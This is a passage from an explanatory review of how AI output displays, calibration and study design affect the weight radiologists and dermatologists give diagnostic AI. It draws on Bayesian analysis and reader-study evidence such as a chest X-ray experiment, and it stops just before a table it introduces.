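# How probability, confidence and explanation displays change the weight clinicians give to diagnostic AI

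## The displays and how their effect is measured

A diagnostic AI is a computer model that estimates which disease a patient has from medical data, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a skin lesion or the patient's notes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) write in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that approved tools in radiology usually support a radiologist, who makes the diagnosis, rather than running on their own. The display is the form in which the clinician sees the AI's output. The same estimate can appear as a single word, a row of percentages, a coloured map or a page of argument, and the choice of display can change what the clinician decides.

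Researchers test how AI displays affect clinicians mainly through reader studies, in which clinicians ("readers") interpret a fixed set of cases with and without AI, or with different displays. How much a reader study can establish depends on what the readers saw, how the researchers measured the AI's influence, and how often the AI was wrong.

### One lesion, seven displays

Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark, uneven spot on a patient's back and runs the picture through a model that recognises seven kinds of skin lesion. The model assigns a percentage to each kind, and the seven percentages add up to 100%. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler built three displays from one such model. The 84% below comes from their illustration, and the other details of this example are hypothetical.

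| Display | What the dermatologist sees |
|---|---|
| Top-one label | "Melanoma" |
| Single disease probability | "Malignant: 84%" |
| Multiclass probabilities | Melanoma 70%, ordinary mole 12%, basal cell carcinoma 9%, actinic keratosis 5%, benign keratosis 3%, dermatofibroma 1%, vascular lesion 0% |
| Stated confidence | "Melanoma. Confidence: moderate" |
| Box or saliency map | The photograph with a rectangle around the spot, or with a colour overlay that is brightest along its lower edge |
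| Similar cases | A row of older photographs with known diagnoses, most of them melanomas and a few of them moles |
| Written explanation | A paragraph arguing from the irregular border and mixed colours to melanoma, and against a mole |

The top-one label gives only the most likely diagnosis. The dermatologist would see the same label if the model had assigned 36% to melanoma and 35% to an ordinary mole. The single probability adds up the three malignant or premalignant classes (70, 9 and 5), which is directly relevant to whether to cut the spot out but doesn't show what it is. Multiclass probabilities give both pieces of information, but the dermatologist has to read seven numbers.

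A label also has a cut-off built into it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common cut-off for choosing the more extensive operation is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries favoured cut-offs from 5% to 40%. A "high risk" label applies a cut-off the developer chose, while a displayed probability such as 15% lets the surgeon choose.

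Stated confidence is a number or word that indicates how certain the AI's answer is. Sometimes it is just the highest probability assigned to any diagnosis, and sometimes it is calculated separately. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) ran the same network many times on each image, switching off a random selection of its units each time. They averaged the resulting probabilities to get the diagnosis, then computed the entropy of that average, which is zero when all the probability is on one diagnosis and highest when it is spread evenly over all seven. They hoped physicians would rely less on the model when the entropy was high.

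A box marks a suspicious region, and a saliency map is a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the model's output. Both have to accompany a label or a percentage, because neither names a disease. Similar-case retrieval shows the past cases that the model ranks as most similar to the present one. It can be used without a label or a percentage, in which case the dermatologist works out the diagnosis from the past cases.

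Written explanations come from language models, which generate a new answer when asked for a different form of answer. The other displays mostly avoid this problem, because percentages, a malignancy score and a label can all be derived from the same seven numbers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave GPT-4 the case of a 59-year-old woman with a mass in a long-blind eye and further masses in her liver. The correct diagnosis was melanoma of the eye. When asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-4 returned metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. When asked for a list of candidates, it returned five, headed by metastatic carcinoma and not including eye melanoma. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, it arrived at metastatic melanoma of the eye. A radiologist comparing these three responses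 would be comparing different diagnoses as well as different displays.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A clinician can take a percentage at face value only if the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given an 80% probability of disease, about 80% have it. Here are two hypothetical models that sort the same 1,000 patients into the same three groups.

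| Group | Patients | With the disease | Observed frequency | Model A's output | Model B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 30 | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Middle | 200 | 80 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 200 | 160 | 80% | 80% | 99% |

Model A is calibrated. Model B is badly overconfident at both high and low probabilities. Of the 200 patients it gives a 99% probability of disease, 40 do not have the disease, and of those it gives a 1% probability, 5% do.

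Neither accuracy nor discrimination reveals the difference between models A and B. Accuracy is the share of patients whom a model labels correctly. With a cut-off at 50%, both models label the high group diseased and everyone else healthy, and both are right about 850 patients in 1,000. Discrimination is the ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on how a model ranks patients, and A and B rank them identically, so both have an AUROC of about 0.88. Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example using ADNEX, which had an AUROC of 0.91 in a validation on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the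 AUROC, but every woman's probability would then fall far below the cut-off for extensive surgery.

A model can also be calibrated without discrimination. In the table, 270 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, so a model that gave all 1,000 a probability of 27% would be calibrated but would not help a clinician distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

Calibration matters when comparing displays because miscalibration can mislead readers who see percentages but is hidden from those who see only a top-one label. Readers who saw only labels could not tell A from B. Readers who saw percentages would get sound numbers from A and misleading ones from B, and they would be right to discount B's 99% to something like 80%. A study that finds readers unmoved by high percentages therefore needs to report whether those percentages were well calibrated.

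### How far the AI moves the reader

If readers give a probability both before and after they see the AI, researchers can compute how much weight they put on it. The method comes from psychology experiments in which one person makes an estimate, receives advice and then revises. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, give the formula, which they take from Harvey and Fischer (1997):

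weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A radiologist who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, sees 80% from the AI and ends at 35% has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, so she gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she kept her original estimate, and a weight of 1 that she adopted the AI's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, point out that the formula treats the final judgement as a weighted average, here 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 20 = 35. They put the usual mean weight between 0.2 and 0.3 for advice in general, not diagnostic AI specifically. Whether 0.25 is too low depends on how informative the advice is compared with what the radiologist already knows.

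Averaging the weights can hide differences in how individual readers use advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model people as declining advice, adopting it or compromising. Four radiologists who each move a quarter of the way toward the AI's number have a mean weight of 0.25, and so do four radiologists of whom one adopts the number and three ignore it, though the two situations are quite different for patients. The formula can also give extreme values when the reader already nearly agrees with the AI. A radiologist who starts at 78%, sees the AI's 80% and ends at 84% gets a weight of 3, and if she had started at 80% the weight would be undefined.

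Across six experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate, or very far from it, than to advice in between. Two displays could therefore produce different weights simply because they were tested on cases with different gaps between the reader's estimate and the AI's. Schultze and colleagues also found that nearby advice raised people's confidence even when they didn't change their estimate, so advice can affect people even when its measured weight is zero.

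When readers give only a diagnosis, there is no distance to measure, so researchers count cases instead. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which the reader changes a first answer after seeing the AI's. Both are easy to compute. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes them as measures of how people do rely on AI, so they don't show whether people should have relied on it. Agreement is especially hard to interpret, because a dermatologist who would have diagnosed melanoma without the AI still counts as agreeing with its diagnosis of melanoma.

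*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance. The most informative cases are those in which the reader's first answer differs from the AI's advice and one of them is right.

| First diagnosis | AI advice | Final diagnosis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The reader accepted a correction |
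| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reader passed up a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader held out against an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful deference |

Ten of the 22 studies measured how often readers accepted the AI's corrections, and nine measured how often they resisted its errors. Ten used a coarser measure based only on the AI's advice and the reader's final answer. Under this measure, readers are classed as over-relying whenever they and the AI both end up wrong, even if the reader was wrong from the start and the AI changed nothing. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, so these measures have mostly been used with people who were not experts in the task.

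A radiologist who passes up a correction does not always reason badly, because she may have had good grounds to doubt advice that later turned out to be right. Researchers can tell whether she discounts the AI (gives it less weight than its information warrants) only from a pattern over many cases.

### Why right and wrong advice need separate figures

Most reader studies report accuracy, and a single accuracy figure mixes two quantities. Let q be the share of the AI's advice that is correct. Then

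overall accuracy = q × accuracy under correct advice + (1 − q) × accuracy under wrong advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. Four of the datasets were medical, two on skin cancer and two on lesions in colonoscopy. The AI was right 77% of the time. The paper's estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Accuracy rose overall because correct advice was more than three times as common as wrong advice. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same behaviour would have produced almost no gain.

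Changing how often the AI is right can reverse a ranking of displays by overall accuracy. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), AI advice was right in 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed correct advice 77.4% of the time and overrode wrong advice 35.4% of the time. If overriding wrong advice counts as a correct answer, overall accuracy was 61.8% with the first interface and 66.9% with the second. The second scored higher because participants followed advice more often, whether it was right or wrong; they were no better at telling good advice from bad. Had the AI been right in only 40% of trials, the first interface would have scored higher, at 53.4% against 52.2%.

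In many experiments, the researchers choose q. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms with 14 false negatives and 14 false positives, so nearly half the cases carried an error. On the false-negative cases, radiologists reading without AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) 32 percent higher than radiologists who used it. This result is evidence about what happens when the AI misses a cancer, but it does not measure the AI's net effect in a clinic, where misses may be much rarer. Overall accuracy on such a set would mostly reflect the mix of cases the researchers chose.

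### Study designs and the bias each invites

The simplest way to compare displays is to give each to a separate group of readers. Each reader sees a case only once, so memory of an earlier reading can't affect the results. But readers differ greatly in skill, and when groups are small, a difference in skill between them can look like an effect of the display. Spitzer and colleagues divided 101 radiologists among four groups, and they acknowledge that unobserved differences in skill, or chance, could explain part of their results.

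In a crossover design, each reader works under every condition and serves as their own comparison, which removes most of that noise. But a radiologist who meets the same X-ray again may recall the AI's earlier output, so researchers leave a gap between readings, called the washout. Lemke and colleagues used 14 days in a 2026 study of five radiologists and 1,200 patients, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Researchers often assume that the washout works, but Agarwal and colleagues tested it. In one of their three designs, radiologists read each of 60 patients' cases four times, in sessions at least two weeks apart, with and without AI and with and without the clinical history. Their judgements shifted toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

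Every reader can work under every condition without seeing any patient twice if each condition uses different patients. Agarwal and colleagues also used this design, with fifteen patients per condition. Because no radiologist reads the same patient with and without AI, the data are poorly suited to working out how a reader combines the AI's number with their own. Practice or fatigue can also favour whichever condition comes late, so the team randomized the order.

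The timing of the AI's output also affects the measurement. In a sequential design, the reader commits to an answer, sees the AI's output and may then revise. Tschandl and colleagues used this design with 302 raters, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. It suits the calculation of a weight or a switch fraction because it records a first answer. But it also gives every reader a second look at the case, which may account for some of the improvement. *Added Value of Deep Learning-based Detection System for Multiple Major Findings* (2021) raises a similar concern about earlier chest X-ray studies, whose results may partly reflect reading order or recall. The design can also bias results in the other direction, because people who have just written down an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on decision support in which suggestions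 helped when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterwards. The order of the steps could therefore partly explain a low weight in a sequential study.

Showing readers the AI's output from the start avoids giving them a second look at the case or having them commit early to an opinion. But researchers then don't record each reader's independent opinion, so they have to estimate it from other readers or from another session.

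The AI's errors can be real or planted. Tschandl and colleagues planted theirs by switching the percentages where the model favoured the correct diagnosis, so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest. Planting gives researchers as many errors as they need, on cases they choose. Real errors, however, tend to occur on cases that people also get wrong. In the data of Berger and colleagues, when a person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's advice agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. Readers would otherwise have got an easy case right, so an error planted there can reduce their accuracy more, but it may also be easier to spot. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so it is safest to treat planted-error results as evidence that readers can be misled, but not as an estimate of how much accuracy they would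 lose with real errors.

Using an AI's real errors also has a drawback, because the AI's accuracy can then differ between displays. Spitzer and colleagues left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The plain diagnosis was correct in 75% of cases and the step-by-step answer in 80%. The list of five was correct in 65% if the right diagnosis had to come first, and in 80% if it could appear anywhere on the list. A group of radiologists could do better with one format simply because it contained more right answers.

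Many of these studies used models much weaker than those of 2026. Tschandl and colleagues used an image classifier with 80.3% accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues used a chest X-ray model from 2019, and Spitzer and colleagues used GPT-4. Their results provide evidence about how readers respond to a display, but little about what AI can now do.

Studies also have to define "correct", and many conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists for the probability of each condition in each patient and counted the condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. An AI that detects something all five experts missed is therefore counted as wrong, and so is a radiologist who follows it. Other studies use different standards, and they also differ on most of the points above. The COMET Initiative, which registers efforts to standardise the outcomes that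 medical studies report, lists a project to agree on outcomes and design guidance for reader studies of AI. The project's rationale is that researchers and regulators still lack a common framework.

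## How much weight an AI probability deserves in theory

To judge whether a radiologist has given the AI's probability too little weight, researchers have to know what probability she should have reached. They can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation requires a number for how much the AI's output adds to what the radiologist already knows, which the usual displays leave out.

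### Combining two probabilities

Suppose 10% of the patients who get a certain scan have a disease. A radiologist studies one patient's scan and puts the probability at 20%. The AI's output for the same scan is 80%. Both the radiologist and the AI are well calibrated.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, 20% is 1/4 and 80% is 4. The rule is then a multiplication:

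odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the disease is present as if it is absent. Before anyone looks at the scan, the odds of disease are 1/9. The AI's output of 80% on its own raises them to 4, so its likelihood ratio is 4 divided by 1/9, or 36. This means that an output of 80% is 36 times as common among patients with the disease as among patients without it.

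The radiologist has already looked at the scan, so she starts from her own odds of 1/4. If her judgement and the AI's are independent, she can multiply her odds by the full 36, which gives odds of 9 and a probability of 90%. Independence here means that her probability doesn't help predict the AI's, either among patients with the disease or among patients without it.

The answer of 90% is higher than both the radiologist's 20% and the AI's 80% because her judgement is also evidence for the disease. Her 20% is twice the base rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Moving from 20% to 90% after seeing the AI's 80% is a weight of advice of about 1.17. If she simply adopted the AI's figure, she would move slightly too little.

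The weight an AI probability deserves depends heavily on the base rate. If half the patients had the disease, an AI output of 80% would have a likelihood ratio of only 4, and the radiologist's 20% would be evidence against the disease. The two would cancel out and leave her at 50%. A display that shows 80% without the base rate therefore omits information she needs to use it.

### When the reader and the AI see the same image

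Independence is a poor assumption when both judgements come from the same scan. The table below uses 10,000 hypothetical patients to show two ways the radiologist's 20% and the AI's 80% might occur together.

| Group | With the disease | Without it | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Radiologist's probability is 20% | 450 | 1,800 | 20% |
| AI's probability is 80% | 360 | 90 | 80% |
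| Both, if independent | 162 | 18 | 90% |
| Both, if their judgements overlap | 108 | 72 | 60% |

The AI gives 80% to 90 healthy patients. The radiologist puts 18 of them at 20% if the two judgements are independent, but 72 if they overlap, because an ambiguous shadow that misleads the AI also makes the radiologist somewhat suspicious. Overlap also reduces the number of sick patients in the last row from 162 to 108, because many scans that the AI rightly puts at 80% show obvious disease, and the radiologist puts those well above 20%.

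Among the patients whom the radiologist put at 20%, the AI's output is 80% for 108 of the 450 who are sick (24%) and 72 of the 1,800 who are healthy (4%). For these patients, an output of 80% therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 1/4 by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

The radiologist and the AI are equally well calibrated in both scenarios, since the first three rows don't change, so calibration alone doesn't determine how much weight an output deserves. If the judgements overlapped as in the last row, a radiologist who moved from 20% to 60% would be exactly right to discount the AI's apparent likelihood ratio from 36 to 6. A researcher who assumed the judgements were independent would conclude that she had stopped 30 percentage points short.

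At the extreme, if the AI only repeated what she had already seen, its likelihood ratio given her judgement would be 1, and she should stay at 20%. Dependence can also make the AI's output stronger evidence. If an AI were especially good at recognising disease in the scans that radiologists tend to put at 20%, its likelihood ratio given her judgement could be higher than 36.

Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of dependence in their chest X-ray data. Radiologists who had not seen the AI's output tended to give higher probabilities where the AI's was higher, both among patients whom the expert panel counted as having a condition and among those it counted as free of it. Radiologists can also use the clinical history, which the AI never saw. In an example from the paper, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and the lack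 of one makes cancer more likely. What a radiologist learns from the history should therefore overlap less with the AI's output than what she learns from the image.

Working out the likelihood ratio of 6 takes a large set of past cases, each with the radiologist's unaided probability, the AI's probability and the correct diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the equivalent for their own radiologists with a machine-learning model that predicted the panel's verdict from both sets of probabilities. A radiologist at work usually has no such estimate and has to guess how much the AI's evidence overlaps with her own.

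### When a new probability changes the decision

Clinicians also have to decide whether to act, for example by ordering a biopsy or operating. If correct decisions cost nothing, a clinician should act when

odds of disease > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician should act when the odds of disease exceed 1/9, which is a probability of 10%. This is the reasoning behind the 10% cut-off for ovarian tumours. Agarwal and colleagues asked their radiologists for both a probability and a follow-up recommendation, and used the two to infer how they weighed the errors. At the median, the radiologists treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at odds of 1/2, or about 33%.

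The radiologist who correctly moves from 20% to 60% changes her decision if her threshold for acting is 33%. If it is 10%, she would have acted anyway. If it is 70%, as it might be for a dangerous operation, she would not act before or after seeing the AI's output. Her weight of advice is 0.67 in all three cases, but a study that recorded only her decisions would find an effect only in the first. An unchanged decision is therefore weak evidence that a clinician ignored the AI.

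### Grether's equation and three kinds of error

To describe how people depart from Bayes' rule, Agarwal and colleagues use an equation from the economist David Grether. In *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980), Grether tested psychologists' claim that people neglect base rates. He stated the claim within a more general model that has Bayes' rule as a special case, and confirmed it for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive. Applied to a reader and an AI, the equation is

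log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(reader's own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI's evidence and d is the weight on the reader's own judgement. Both weights apply to log-odds, so they differ from the weight of advice, which measures movement in percentage points. When b and d are both 1 and the likelihood ratio takes the reader's judgement into account, the equation is Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b below d and automation bias as b above d. The table applies the equation to the radiologist at 20%, in the scenario where the correct likelihood ratio is 6.

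| How she updates | b | d | Likelihood ratio she uses | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | 6 | 60% |
| Underweights the AI | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 38% |
| Overweights the AI | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 79% |
| Ignores dependence | 1 | 1 | 36 | 90% |
| Ignores dependence and underweights the AI | 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 60% |

Underweighting the AI wastes information, but it can't make her decision worse on average than it would have been without the AI, as long as d is 1 and she uses the correct likelihood ratio. With b anywhere between 0 and 1, she ends up between 20% and 60%. If that takes her across her threshold for action, the threshold is below 60%, and acting is the right choice. If it doesn't, she does what she would have done without the AI. With b at 0.3 and a threshold of 33%, for example, she would reach only 30% and not act, although acting is the right choice at 60%. The same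 argument works in reverse when the AI's evidence lowers her probability. The guarantee holds only on average because, even when 60% is the correct probability, four in ten such patients don't have the disease.

The guarantee depends on d being 1. Suppose the AI's output adds no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but seeing it makes the radiologist less sure of her own reading and d falls to 0.5. Her probability rises from 20% to 33%, and with a threshold of 25% she would act when she shouldn't.

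A clinician who gives an AI's output too much weight can make a worse decision than she would have made without it. Suppose she acts only when the probability of disease is above 70%. She would not have acted without the AI, and she should not act at the correct probability of 60%, but overweighting the AI raises her estimate to 79%, so she acts.

Ignoring dependence can cause the same overshoot, since 90% is also above 70%. It can also move her in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's output is 15% instead of 80%. Taken alone, this is weak evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, because it is above the base rate of 10%. But the radiologist has already put the same scan at 20%, and among scans like that, an output as low as 15% may be more common in healthy patients. If its likelihood ratio given her judgement is 0.7, she should drop to 15%. If she treats the output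 as independent evidence, she rises to 28% and may order an unnecessary biopsy. Even if she underweights it, with b at 0.5, she rises to 24%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any positive values of b and d, and at any threshold, a reader who ignores dependence can meet cases in which the AI makes her expected outcome worse.

In the last row of the table, two errors happen to cancel, because the square root of 36 is 6. The same habit would leave her at 60% when the AI's evidence was independent and the right answer was 90%. Because the overlap between reader and AI varies, a fixed discount can be about right on average but wrong in many cases. This may be a realistic worry, because in the model that best fitted Agarwal and colleagues' data, radiologists ignored dependence and underweighted the AI, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

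### Conservatism in updating

Psychologists were studying underweighted evidence decades before these experiments. Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results* (1973), describe the usual task. One bag holds 70 red chips and 30 blue, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter chooses a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back, while the subject estimates the probability that it is the mostly red bag. One red chip should raise the estimate from 50% to 70%, and a second red chip should raise it to 84%.

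Most people revise their opinions less than Bayes' rule prescribes, which psychologists call conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing*, Edwards (1968) reported that the changes were orderly and usually proportional to the prescribed ones, but too small. As a first approximation, people needed two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should have. That corresponds to a b between 0.2 and 0.5 in Grether's equation. Edwards thought the main cause was that people understand each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces badly. Others suggested that people misjudge each piece, or that they avoid stating extreme probabilities. If the last explanation is right, some of the discounting that researchers measure in radiologists could be reluctance to report a number like 90%, even when they believe it.

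Winkler and Murphy objected that conservatism might be an artefact of the laboratory. Chips drawn at random with replacement are independent, but real pieces of evidence often repeat one another. People used to redundant evidence might treat the chips as redundant too, and so update less than they should. They cited experiments in which more realistic tasks reduced or removed conservatism. When subjects judged evidence about the heights of men and women, for example, conservatism was about half as great as in comparable experiments with chips.

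This objection applies well to diagnostic AI, where the evidence really is redundant, and a habit of discounting might help radiologists more than it helps people drawing chips. But the discount would have to vary with how much the evidence overlaps, and Agarwal and colleagues' estimates suggest that radiologists' discounting does not.

A later objection is that people sometimes update too much. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that conservatism shrank as each piece of evidence became less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths in the simplest part of their experiment. Participants updated too little on strong evidence and too much on weak evidence, and treated the very weakest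 as about twice as strong as it was. The switch from too much to too little came at evidence that should move a person from 50% to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier researchers had mostly missed this because they rarely tested weak evidence. Augenblick and colleagues cite a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions, none of which used evidence that should move a person from 50% to less than 60%.

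The participants were not clinicians reading scans, so the exact figures may not apply to clinicians. If the fitted curve did apply to the radiologist in the example, she would treat a likelihood ratio of 36 as roughly 10. She would also give too much weight to outputs close to the base rate, which carry little information, so a single value of b could not describe both errors.

### Egocentric discounting of advice

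A second line of research concerns advice from other people. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions, which they called egocentric discounting. They attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. A bare percentage from an AI comes without reasons, so on this account it should be especially easy to discount. A few visible errors might also do lasting damage to a reader's trust.

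In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw an estimate drawn at random from those of 50 other people and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. They gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it an average weight below one half. Their estimates became more accurate, but by less than they could have. Yaniv also cites work by Lim and O'Connor in which people favoured their own forecasts over statistical ones, which is closer to the situation of a clinician using an AI.

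It makes sense to discount advice somewhat. In Yaniv's studies, people who knew more about the questions gave advice less weight, which is reasonable if the adviser is no better than average. *Context of advice* notes that the correct weight is unclear in many experiments. When the adviser is an expert, weighting the advice equally with one's own opinion still gives it too little weight. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can be harmful. Clinicians who have used biased or badly tested software may be cautious for a similar reason, though caution that is sensible in general can still be wrong for a well-validated model.

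There is also a mathematical reason not to apply the benchmark from these studies to diagnosis. Averaging usually works well for estimates of a quantity such as a date, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, though Yaniv notes in *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* that the gain shrinks as the opinions become more correlated. But a probability summarises evidence, and two people with separate evidence for a disease should together be more confident than either is alone. Averaging 20% and 80% gives 50%, whereas Bayes' rule gave 90% with independent judgements and 60% with overlapping ones. The correct weights of advice were 1.17 and 0.67, so the students' mean weight of 0.27 would be too low in either case. That weight would move the radiologist from 20% to about 36%, which would be correct only if the AI's likelihood ratio given her own judgement were about 2.3.

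## Experiments that record clinicians' own probabilities

To compare a clinician's updating with Bayes' rule, researchers need the clinician's probability for the same patient with and without the AI. Most reader studies record only a diagnosis. The main exception is the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who first released their paper in 2023 and have since revised it. The estimates below come from the August 2026 version, in which they calculated the Bayesian benchmark with gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They used a different method in a November 2025 draft and reached the same main conclusions, but estimates from older versions may differ.

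### The chest X-ray experiment

The 227 radiologists read X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. Most worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with AI probabilities, some with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results) and some with both.

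The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The display listed a percentage for each finding, and the percentages didn't have to add up to 100% because a patient can have several findings at once. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 example X-rays with its outputs.

The radiologists rated the probability of each finding on a slider divided into six labelled ranges, such as "unlikely" for 30% to 50% and "likely" for 70% to 90%. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest). The five-expert panel decided which findings counted as present.

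| Radiologists | Patients each | How readings with and without AI compare |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Different patients in each condition |
| 33 | 60 | The same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | The same patients, first without AI and then with it |

The estimates of how much weight radiologists gave the AI come from the 68 people in the last two designs.

### Average results

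The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and a radiologist's would have reached 0.88.

The 78% depends partly on the choice of experts. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the expert panel with the average judgement of the other participants, the AI outperformed only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. When they kept the panel but dropped the cases on which it was undecided, the AI outperformed 61%. A safer conclusion is that the AI was about as good as a typical radiologist, and possibly much better, so its output deserved serious attention.

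Without AI, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by about 21 percentage points on average. Seeing the AI's output reduced that gap by 18.3%. This roughly corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 to 0.3 that is usual for advice in general, although the two measures aren't identical.

Shifting their probabilities toward the AI's did not make the radiologists more accurate. Without AI or clinical history, their probabilities differed from the panel's verdict (counted as 0% or 100%) by an average of 22.6 points. AI widened this gap by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, while clinical history narrowed it by 0.9 points, or 4%. AI also slowed the radiologists down by about 4%.

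### When the AI helped and when it did harm

The average effect was roughly zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was below 20%, but made both their probabilities and their follow-up decisions worse when it was in the middle of the range. Very few patients had an AI probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about those cases.

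Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by what the radiologist had thought without AI. Seeing the AI's output helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of this apparent harm may be due to chance, because a radiologist who gives an unusually low probability at one reading will tend to give a higher one at another, with or without AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem, so the evidence that mid-range outputs cause harm is stronger.

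Underweighting alone can't explain that harm, because it would only have made the gains smaller. The radiologists must also have been making another mistake.

### What the estimated weights mean

Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of Grether's equation. In the first, radiologists treat the AI's output as independent of what they have already seen. In the other two, they allow for the overlap, either for the finding in question or for all the findings together. The first version fitted far better, with a misfit statistic of 3 against 32 and 29, and it produced the estimates of 0.26 for b (the weight on the AI's evidence) and 0.88 for d (the weight on the reader's own judgement).

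The size of the discount depends on this choice. If radiologists allowed for overlap across all findings, the estimates would be 0.53 for b and 1.02 for d. Radiologists underweight the AI in all three versions, but 0.26 is correct only if they also ignore the overlap.

Take again the radiologist who puts a disease at 20% when the base rate is 10%, and then sees an AI output of 80%. Taken alone, the output has a likelihood ratio of 36. With the estimated weights, her final odds are

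36^0.26 × (1/4)^0.88 ≈ 2.54 × 0.295 ≈ 0.75

which is a probability of about 43%. The correct answer was 60% if her judgement overlapped with the AI's and 90% if the two were independent, so she stops short in both cases. Her weight of advice is 0.38.

With d at 0.88, even an output that carried no information would move her from 20% to about 23%.

### Why a mid-range probability raises readers' estimates

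If the base rate of a disease is 10%, a calibrated AI output of 30% is moderately strong evidence that the patient has it. The output raises the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But it looks like mild reassurance, because the patient still probably doesn't have the disease.

The table shows where the estimated weights would take radiologists with different starting points. The base rate is 10% throughout.

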